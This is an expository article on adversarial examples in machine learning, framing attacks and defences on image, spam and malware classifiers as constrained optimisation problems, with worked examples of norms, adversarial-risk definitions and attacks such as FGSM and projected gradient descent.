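# Adversarial examples as optimisation problems: formal accounts of attack and defence in machine learning

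## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and optimisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a picture of a pig beside a copy with faint noise added. A person sees the same pig in both, but the model labels the copy an airliner. Spammers used a cruder version of this method against email filters years before anyone tried it on photographs, adding innocent words to their messages until the filter let them through.

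The words "slightly" and "wrong" are too vague to prove much about, so researchers express both as numbers. Searching for an adversarial example then becomes a problem in optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the best choice among those a set of rules allows.

### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, x has 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values, and for a colour picture it has three values per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a neural network as computing raw scores, called logits, and then applying a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits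 of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

People read these numbers as probabilities, which is convenient but sometimes badly misleading. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered digits to fool a network trained on MNIST, and it misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the three-class example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. The user cares about the count of errors, but that count jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes and is flat everywhere else, so its slope gives no information about how to reduce errors. Cross-entropy is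 a smooth function used in place of the count, known as a surrogate loss.

Training picks the model's parameters θ, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make the average loss over N labelled examples small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The procedure repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves θ a short step downhill.

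With θ held fixed, the same loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently, as it does the one used in training. For example, suppose the score for the correct class is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.25), so that the score is 0.75. The score's gradient with respect to the weights is the input, (0.5, 0.25), and its gradient with respect to the input is the weights, (2, −1). Training uses the first gradient to adjust the weights, while an attacker uses the second to adjust the input. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.45.

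This effect is modest with two inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it grows with the number of inputs, even when no single change gets larger. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. Images have thousands of inputs, so small changes to each can add up to a large shift.

Ordinary training also does nothing to prevent this vulnerability. It minimises the average loss over natural examples, and its objective includes no attacker. Mądry and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be surprised that normally trained models are vulnerable. These models meet their training objective, but people expected something that the objective did not include.

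### Measuring a small change

The perturbation δ is the change made to an input x, so the attacked input is x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The three norms that matter most here are given by $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p → ∞.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (3, −4, 0) | δ = (7, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | 7 |
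| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 5 | 7 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 7 |

The two perturbations have the same ℓ1 norm, although one changes only a single coordinate. An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change but leaves the attacker free to choose where it goes, and this gap is the subject of *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026).

The budget ε is the largest size a perturbation may have, measured in a specified norm. For images, papers often write ε as a fraction of 255, because 8-bit image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and researchers divide by 255 to bring the values into the range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 on the original scale. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has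 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. A perturbation that changes each of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Shirian and colleagues use an ℓ1 budget of 4 on the same images.

The most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, uses an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors pick out images perturbed with this budget almost perfectly, and calls the budget unrealistically strong. Far smaller changes can cause errors. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255 that no viewer could notice. Goodfellow and colleagues treat 1/255 as a natural lower limit, since an 8-bit file discards anything finer and a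 sensible classifier has no reason to react to it. Above that limit, mathematics doesn't determine ε, and choosing it requires a judgement about people and pictures.

### Optimisation under constraints

A constrained optimisation problem has a variable, which the solver may choose; an objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise; and constraints, the conditions any answer must meet. The choices that meet every constraint form the feasible set. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the diet problem as an example. The variable is the amount of each food, the objective is the total cost, and the constraints are that the diet must contain a minimum of every nutrient and that no amount can be negative. The feasible set contains every healthy diet, and the solution is the cheapest of them.

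An attack on a classifier fits the same mould. The variable is δ. The objective is the loss at x + δ, with θ fixed. The feasible set is the perturbation set Δ, which holds all the changes the attacker may make:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Often Δ is a ball, meaning every δ whose norm is at most ε, but it can be any set that somebody writes down. Shirian and colleagues combine a limit B on the total change with a cap c on each coordinate, and also require that the result still be a valid image:

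$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A solution is locally optimal if no feasible point nearby is better, and globally optimal if no feasible point anywhere is better. The function x³ − 3x has a local minimum at x = 1, where its value is −2, but it falls without limit as x becomes very negative. A search that starts near 1 and moves downhill will therefore stop at 1 and miss far lower values. Boyd and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a convex problem, which is roughly one that minimises a bowl-shaped objective over a feasible set without dents or holes. Their result does not cover the loss of a neural network. An attacker who finds an adversarial example has shown that one exists for that input, but a failed search does not show that none exists, because it may have stopped at a local optimum.

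### From spam filters to image classifiers

The formal treatment began with *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which described email spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence for or against spam word by word. The adversary already faced a constrained optimisation problem, which was to find the lowest-cost set of changes that together would make the filter classify the message as legitimate.

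They tested this on a mailing-list archive with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the original spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, naive Bayes missed all 481. A filter that accounted for the spammer's best move missed 93. This recovery depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter anticipates the exact strategy the spammer uses. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about an unknown linear filter to beat it.

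Spam filters of this kind are simple enough to attack by choosing words from a list. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, online 2017) extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Suppose a positive score g(x) means "malicious". Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker minimises g(x) while staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of x⁰. The algorithm repeatedly takes a step down the gradient and, if the new point is farther than $d_{\max}$ from x⁰, projects it back to the edge of the feasible set.

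Their main test used a detector that looks for malware in PDF files by counting keywords in each file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they constrained the attack to only increase the counts. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, almost always failed after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the attack added the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the upper limit, then moved to the next.

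Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same test, but much of this apparent robustness was due to a failure of the search. Their scores had flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, so for most of the malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that drew the search towards known legitimate files, the descent continued and evasion became much more successful.

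Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the question to deep image classifiers and coined the name "adversarial examples". They turned the problem around. Biggio's group had fixed the distance and pushed the score down; Szegedy's fixed the wrong label l that they wanted and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

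Here f(x) is the label the classifier assigns to x, and the last condition, the "box", keeps every pixel within its valid range. Solving this problem exactly is hard in general, so they replaced the condition on the label with a loss term and ran a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser.

For every network and sample studied, the approximation produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. Random sampling around an image will therefore seldom find an adversarial example, and a test with random noise is a poor guide to what a deliberate search can find.

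In *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026) trace the same history from Dalvi through Biggio to Szegedy, then continue to stronger attacks and to adversarial training, which formulates the defence as a min-max problem.

### Surveys and formalisms

"Adversarial classification", "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" mean much the same thing, but a newcomer could read the three founding papers without realising this. Surveys help clear up such confusion. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), for instance, treats the terms as equivalent. Surveys also sort published attacks and defences into categories, for instance by what the attacker knows or what the defence modifies. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) presents taxonomies for attacks and for defences and uses them to classify existing methods.

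A formalism defines the problem that the methods try to solve by specifying the variable, the objective and the feasible set. An attack is then one attempt to solve that problem. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an example. Many works combine a formalism with other material. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's ten-year review of the field, also formulates evasion and poisoning (tampering with the training data) as cases of a single optimisation problem.

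Shirian and colleagues ran a standard ℓ1 attack with a fixed total budget on ViT-B/16, an image classifier. The attack succeeded on 63.50% of the images that the model had classified correctly when individual coordinates were uncapped, and on 67.25% when they were capped at 4/255. A taxonomy can record both runs as ℓ1 attacks, but the formal statement also shows that the uncapped search missed adversarial examples for some images. Every perturbation that respects the cap also belongs to the uncapped feasible set, so at least 67.25% of those images must have an adversarial example within the uncapped budget.

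## Stating an adversarial example as a constrained search

The attacks of Biggio's and Szegedy's groups are both special cases of one definition. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, take a model f and an input x, and look for a second input x* that meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: x* belongs to a set X̃ of inputs that the attacker may submit.
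2. Distance: x* lies within α of x, by some chosen measure μ(x, x*).
3. Target behaviour: a condition A(x, x*, β) holds, which describes what the attacker wants the model to do. The number β sets how large the effect must be.

If some x* meets all three conditions, the model has failed at x. This is a local property because it concerns a single input. Measures such as robust accuracy come from checking many inputs one by one.

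The box in Szegedy's problem is an admissibility constraint. Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy (2021) impose it too in *IFT 6756*, a set of lecture notes on game theory and machine learning. The rule in Biggio's PDF attack that keyword counts may only go up is also an admissibility constraint. No limit on a norm could express that rule, because δ and −δ have the same norm.

The third constraint distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t and needs f(x*) = t, for example "airliner" for the picture of a pig. In an untargeted attack, any change of label counts, so the condition is f(x*) ≠ f(x). With ten classes, nine labels satisfy this condition, so the distance to the nearest error is the smallest of the nine targeted distances. Dreossi and colleagues note that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find and harder to defend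 against.

The distance and target constraints can cover more than one image. Athalye and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that keep working when rotated or shifted. Dreossi and colleagues fit this into the same three constraints by averaging over random transformations. The average distance between the transformed images must stay below ε, and the average log-probability of the target class must reach β.

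### Two optimisation problems from one definition

The definition has two adjustable numbers, α for distance and β for effect. Fixing one and optimising the other gives two problems. The attacker can demand an error and make the distance as small as possible:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in \tilde{X}$$

Here y is the correct label. The attacker can instead limit the size of δ to a budget ε and maximise the loss over Δ, which now contains every δ within that budget for which x + δ is admissible.

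*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls methods for the first problem "minimum-norm attacks" and methods for the second "fixed-budget attacks". Szegedy's formulation is minimum-norm, and Biggio's is fixed-budget.

An error exists within budget ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε. If some admissible perturbation of size at most ε causes an error, it satisfies every constraint of the minimum-norm problem, so the minimum d*(x) is at most ε. Conversely, if d*(x) ≤ ε, the perturbation that achieves this minimum causes an error and fits within the budget.

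The argument requires a convention for ties between classes. If a tie counts as correct, points just beyond the boundary are errors but points on it are not, so there is no smallest perturbation that causes an error. Counting ties as errors removes this problem.

A more serious gap arises when the fixed-budget attacker maximises cross-entropy, because the argument is about errors and cross-entropy is only a surrogate for them. Suppose a model has three classes, the first of which is correct, and the attacker can reach two points within the budget. At one, the model's probabilities are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which gives a loss of 0.92 and a correct prediction. At the other, they are (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which gives a loss of 0.80 and an error. An attacker who solves the problem perfectly will choose the first point and fail, although the second is an adversarial example. This can't happen with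 two classes, since the prediction is wrong whenever the loss exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With more classes, the two problems match if the attacker minimises the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. The smallest margin within the budget is zero or negative exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε.

The minimum-norm problem is the more informative of the two, because one solution per input settles every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy over N test inputs as

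$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[d^*(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

where 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose five test images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The model already misclassifies the first image, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.015, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 0.1. Nobody has to run another attack to get these figures. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as an advantage of the minimum-norm form: an evaluator can pick the budget after the attack has finished.

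Solving the fixed-budget problem once shows only whether d*(x) is above or below the chosen ε. Solving it for several values of ε narrows down the distance, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so the smallest margin never increases as ε grows. If d*(x) is known to be between 0 and 0.1, one can test 0.05, then 0.025 or 0.075 depending on the result, and continue halving the range. Ten exact solutions narrow it to a width of about 0.0001.

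Exact solutions are rarely available for neural networks. *AttackBench* describes the minimum-norm problem as the harder one in practice, because the attacker has to find an error and also shrink the perturbation that causes it. Any perturbation an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest one, so, as Scionis and colleagues point out, attacks give only upper bounds on d*(x). Using these bounds in the formula can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it.

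The choice of budget can decide which model looks better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. Three of them had the following error rates:

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
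| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training is more robust at the smallest budget and less robust at the other two. The paper also proves that, for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there exist a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. In its sample of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for only one budget. Rankings of later defences also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget for 20 defended CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places.

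### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear model, both problems have exact one-line solutions. Suppose a two-class model computes the score w·x, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant term, and a positive score means the correct class. For the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε can move every input by up to ε. To lower the score most, the attacker moves each input by ε against the sign of its weight, lowering the first and third and raising the second. These moves reduce the score by 2ε, ε and 0.5ε, or 3.5ε in total, so it reaches zero at ε = 1/3.5 ≈ 0.286. At a budget of 0.3, the attacked input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and its score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.05, so it is misclassified. Godbout and colleagues use the same coordinate-by-coordinate argument to derive a one-step attack on neural networks, with the gradient of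 the loss in place of the weights.

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker should change only the input with the most effect per unit. A one-unit change can lower the score by 2 in the first input, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The attacker therefore changes only the first, and the score reaches zero after a change of 1/2 = 0.5. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is directly opposite the weight vector, whose length is √5.25 ≈ 2.291, and the score reaches zero at a distance of 1/2.291 ≈ 0.436.

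| Norm that limits δ | Norm of w that matters | Distance to the boundary | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3.5 | 0.286 | (−0.286, +0.286, −0.286) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 2.291 | 0.436 | (−0.381, +0.190, −0.095) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 2 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

The pairs in the first two columns are dual norms. The norm dual to ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ counts as 0. Duality gives the most that any perturbation within the budget can change a linear score, an identity that *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses in its proofs:

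$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q$$

The distance to the boundary is therefore the size of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Risse and colleagues first prove that no attack can be smaller than this. By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖p‖w‖q. A perturbation that cancels the score must satisfy |w·δ| ≥ |score|, so its size is at least |score|/‖w‖q. They then construct an attack of exactly this size that brings the score to zero. The lower bound and the attack match for a linear model, but for neural networks there is usually a gap between the best known attack and the best known proof.

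*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance from x to the boundary geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches the boundary. With three inputs, an ℓ∞ ball is a cube. If the boundary is a plane, the cube usually touches it first at a corner, where all three inputs have changed by the same amount. An ℓ1 ball is an octahedron and usually touches the plane first at a tip, where only one input has changed.

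For a single linear model, switching norms only rescales the distances. In the example, every input's ℓ1 distance is 3.5/2 = 1.75 times its ℓ∞ distance, so the graph of robust accuracy against budget stretches by that factor along the budget axis. With two models, the choice of norm can change which one is more robust at a given input. A second model with weights (2.4, −0.6, −0.2) also gives the input a score of 1.0. The input's ℓ∞ distance under this model is 1/3.2 ≈ 0.313, so a budget of 0.3 is too small to change the second model's prediction, although it can change the first's. But the input's ℓ1 distance is only 1/2.4 ≈ 0.417 under the second model, against 0.5 under the first.

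These formulas leave out the admissibility constraint. If inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 attack in the table is only just admissible, because it lowers the first input from 0.5 to exactly 0. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, the formula gives a score of 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. But the first input can't go below 0, so the attacker has to use the remaining 0.1 on the second input, and the score falls only to −0.1. In general, the dual-norm distance is a lower bound on the smallest admissible perturbation, and it is exact if the perturbation that achieves it keeps the input inside the box.

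### Three meanings of adversarial risk

The target-behaviour constraint depends on how we define a successful attack. The untargeted condition f(x*) ≠ f(x) compares two predictions, while the optimisation problems above compare a prediction with the label y of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare with the prediction at the perturbed input. Let h be the classifier, c the function that gives every input its true class, and x′ an input within distance r of x.

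| Definition | The attack on x succeeds if some x′ has |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

In each case, the adversarial risk is the probability that an attack on a randomly drawn x can succeed. All three concern whether a suitable x′ exists, but finding one may be computationally infeasible.

The definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input, so that h(x) = c(x), and a small perturbation never changes the true class, so that c(x) = c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption truth proximity. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk agree under truth proximity alone, but prediction-change risk needs both assumptions to agree with the other two.

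An example shows what happens without them. Let x be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, let the true class be 1 if x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the budget r be 0.1. Consider three classifiers: one that always outputs 0, one that is always right, and one whose threshold is slightly too high, at 0.55.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
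|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The constant classifier has no prediction-change risk because its output never changes. A researcher who reports only this kind of risk could get a perfect result from a classifier that ignores its input, so the figure means little without the ordinary error. The constant classifier's corrupted-instance risk equals its ordinary error of 0.50. Its error-region risk is 0.60 because this measure also counts the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. The classifier labels those inputs correctly, but an attacker can move them across the true boundary, where the correct label is 1 and the classifier still outputs 0.

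The perfect classifier produces the opposite pattern. Its error-region risk is zero because it never errs. Under the other two definitions its risk is 0.20, because an attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary and change the prediction. The correct label also changes at the boundary, so these definitions count correct predictions as failures.

Corrupted-instance risk is the same for the perfect classifier and the one with its threshold at 0.55. Moving the threshold up by 0.05 makes some class 1 inputs vulnerable and the same number of class 0 inputs safe, and the risk stays at 0.20 for any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who trains a model to minimise this risk therefore has no reason to prefer the correct threshold.

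*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case. The paper calls corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and error-region risk "exact in the ball". In its example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the true class is the parity of some of the bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Flipping any one of these bits changes the true class, so with a budget of a single bit, the true function itself has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, the worst possible value.

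Either corrupted-instance risk or error-region risk can be the larger. In the numerical example, if all inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.45, the constant classifier would have a corrupted-instance risk of 0 and an error-region risk of 1. For the perfect classifier on the original inputs, corrupted-instance risk is larger. A bound on one risk therefore does not bound the other unless truth proximity holds.

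The difference also appears in models learned from data. Diochnos and colleagues drew random strings of 100 bits and tried to learn a conjunction, a rule that is true only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Their algorithm starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a positive example. If the true list has 20 bits or more, a random string is positive less than once in a million draws. The 7,232 training strings almost never included a positive one, so the algorithm kept all 100 bits. The resulting rule answers "false" for nearly every string and is rarely wrong.

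They then computed how many bits an attacker must flip on average. To change the learned rule's answer from "false" to "true", the attacker must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips, so the rule looks very robust by the first two definitions. But if the true list has 20 bits, about 10 flips make the correct answer "true" while the learned rule still answers "false". This is an error by any ordinary standard, but only the error-region definition counts it as one.

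Diochnos, Gourdeau and their co-authors prefer the error-region definition for theoretical work. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also adopts it, because its learning problems have many inputs near the true boundary. The drawback of this definition is that it requires knowing the true class of every perturbed input. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, corrupted-instance risk requires only the classifier and the original input's label, and every test set includes that label. This is why the maximum-loss problem keeps y fixed while δ varies, and why published robust accuracies are estimates of one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

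Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object to keeping y fixed and propose a fourth definition that uses a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the model agrees with g on the original input and the perturbation changes the model's class but not g's. In the numerical example, with the true class as the reference, the adversarial risk under this definition is 0 for the perfect classifier and 0.10 for the one with its threshold at 0.55. It is also 0 for the constant classifier, whose mistakes all count as ordinary error.

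The choice of definition affects the well-known claim that models must give up some accuracy to become robust. Suggala and colleagues consider a learner that can choose any classifier and minimises ordinary risk plus a multiple of adversarial risk. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, then under their definition every solution is as accurate as the reference, so there is no trade-off. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the same guarantee holds only if some maximally accurate classifier keeps its answer constant within ε of almost every input. If none does, a large enough weight on adversarial risk leads to a less accurate solution.

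They checked this on points drawn from two squares whose nearest edges lay 1 unit on either side of the best boundary. The labels were noisy, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Linear models trained with ℓ∞ budgets up to 1 reached this minimum, but with larger budgets the error could rise above it. Part of the reported trade-off may therefore come from the definition. The size of that part depends on whether real data have such a gap between classes.

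Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images of different classes in the usual image collections. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They concluded that robustness must start to reduce accuracy when the perturbation budget reaches this distance. For corrupted-instance risk, however, this happens at half the distance, because the midpoint between the two images is then within the budget of both, and no classifier can give it two labels. Half the CIFAR-10 distance is 0.135, more than four times the usual budget of 8/255, while half the traffic-sign distance is 0.035, barely above that budget. These measurements cover only pairs of images in the collections, and a person might assign a new class to a perturbed image well before it reached another image in the collection.

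## Attack algorithms as approximate solvers

Practical attacks on large neural networks solve the two problems of the previous section only approximately. Each attack has an objective, a constraint and a solver, the procedure that searches for the best δ. Attacks with very different names often differ in only one of these parts.

| Attack | Objective | Constraint | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | High loss | Each input changes by at most ε | One step |
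| Projected gradient descent | High loss | δ stays in the perturbation set | Many small steps, each corrected to stay in the set |
| DeepFool | Small δ | The label changes | Repeated linear approximations |
| Carlini-Wagner | Small δ, plus a penalty until the target class wins | Valid pixel values | Gradient descent, repeated for different penalty weights |
| Expectation over transformations | High average probability of the target class | Small average visible change | Gradient steps on random samples |
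| Min-max attack | Low loss for the attacker on the hardest of several models | δ stays in the perturbation set | Alternating steps on δ and on the models' weights |
| Black-box attacks | Any of the above | Any of the above | Search using only the model's outputs |

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2021. Their original results are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods. For example, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) compares its new attack with two versions of projected gradient descent and a 2025 attack that has a different objective.

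### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x with a linear approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for small δ

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g·δ. This is the linear problem of the previous section, with g in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the solution moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

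$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁. The attack uses one gradient computation, about as much computation as one training step on the same image. With an ℓ2 budget, the same derivation gives a step of length ε along g itself.

For a linear model with two classes, the method is exact. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score for the correct class. This loss is nonlinear, but it always falls as s rises, so the perturbation that lowers s the most also raises the loss the most. The gradient g of the loss is a negative multiple of the weights w, so ε sign(g) equals −ε sign(w), the perturbation that lowers s the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised this to 99%, and no other attack within the same budget could have caused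 more errors.

A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, and then a single step can fail badly. Suppose a model has two inputs, the attacker may change each by up to 1, and the margin is

$$m(\delta_1,\delta_2) = 3 - 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 3\delta_1\delta_2$$

The attacker wants m to be negative. At the starting point, raising either input lowers the margin, so the fast gradient sign method raises both by 1. The margin at (1, 1) is 3 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 3, the same as at the starting point. But at (1, −1) it is −1, so an adversarial example exists. The method misses it because its linear approximation leaves out the last term, in which the two inputs interact.

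### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Gradient: compute the gradient of the loss at the current input x + δ.
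2. Step: move every input by a fixed amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
3. Projection: if δ has left the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point in the set.
4. Restart: after a fixed number of rounds of steps 1 to 3, begin again at another random point in the set, and keep the best result of all the runs.

The first three steps fit in one line, where Π is the projection:

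$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent takes steps to increase the loss, despite its name, which comes from the convention of writing optimisation problems as minimisations. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each value to the allowed range.

In the two-input example, with α = 0.5 and the margin as the objective, PGD finds the error that the single step missed:

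| Steps taken | δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 |

The third step would have taken the first input to 1.5, and the projection returned it to 1. A run that starts at (−0.8, 0.8) reaches (−1, 1) after one step and stays there with a margin of 1, because every small move that the constraint allows increases the margin. This is a local optimum, worse than the result of the first run, and restarts reduce the risk of getting stuck at such a point.

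Attacks on undefended networks usually need very few steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a budget of 4/255 and steps a quarter of that size, the median successful attack took three steps. Testing defended networks takes much more computation, because attacks on some images succeed only after thousands of steps. The usual advice is to allow at least 1,000.

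Many of these steps are wasted. Suppose the loss along one edge of the ball peaks at 0.3 and the step size is 0.5. From 0, a run moves past the peak to 0.5, then back to 0, and repeats this forever. Each step depends only on the current point, so once a run returns to a point it has already visited, it keeps repeating the same points. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop at the first repeated point, which gives the same answer as a full run and removed up to 96% of the computation. They also report that on ImageNet, plain PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench obtains with a combination of attacks that needs more computation.

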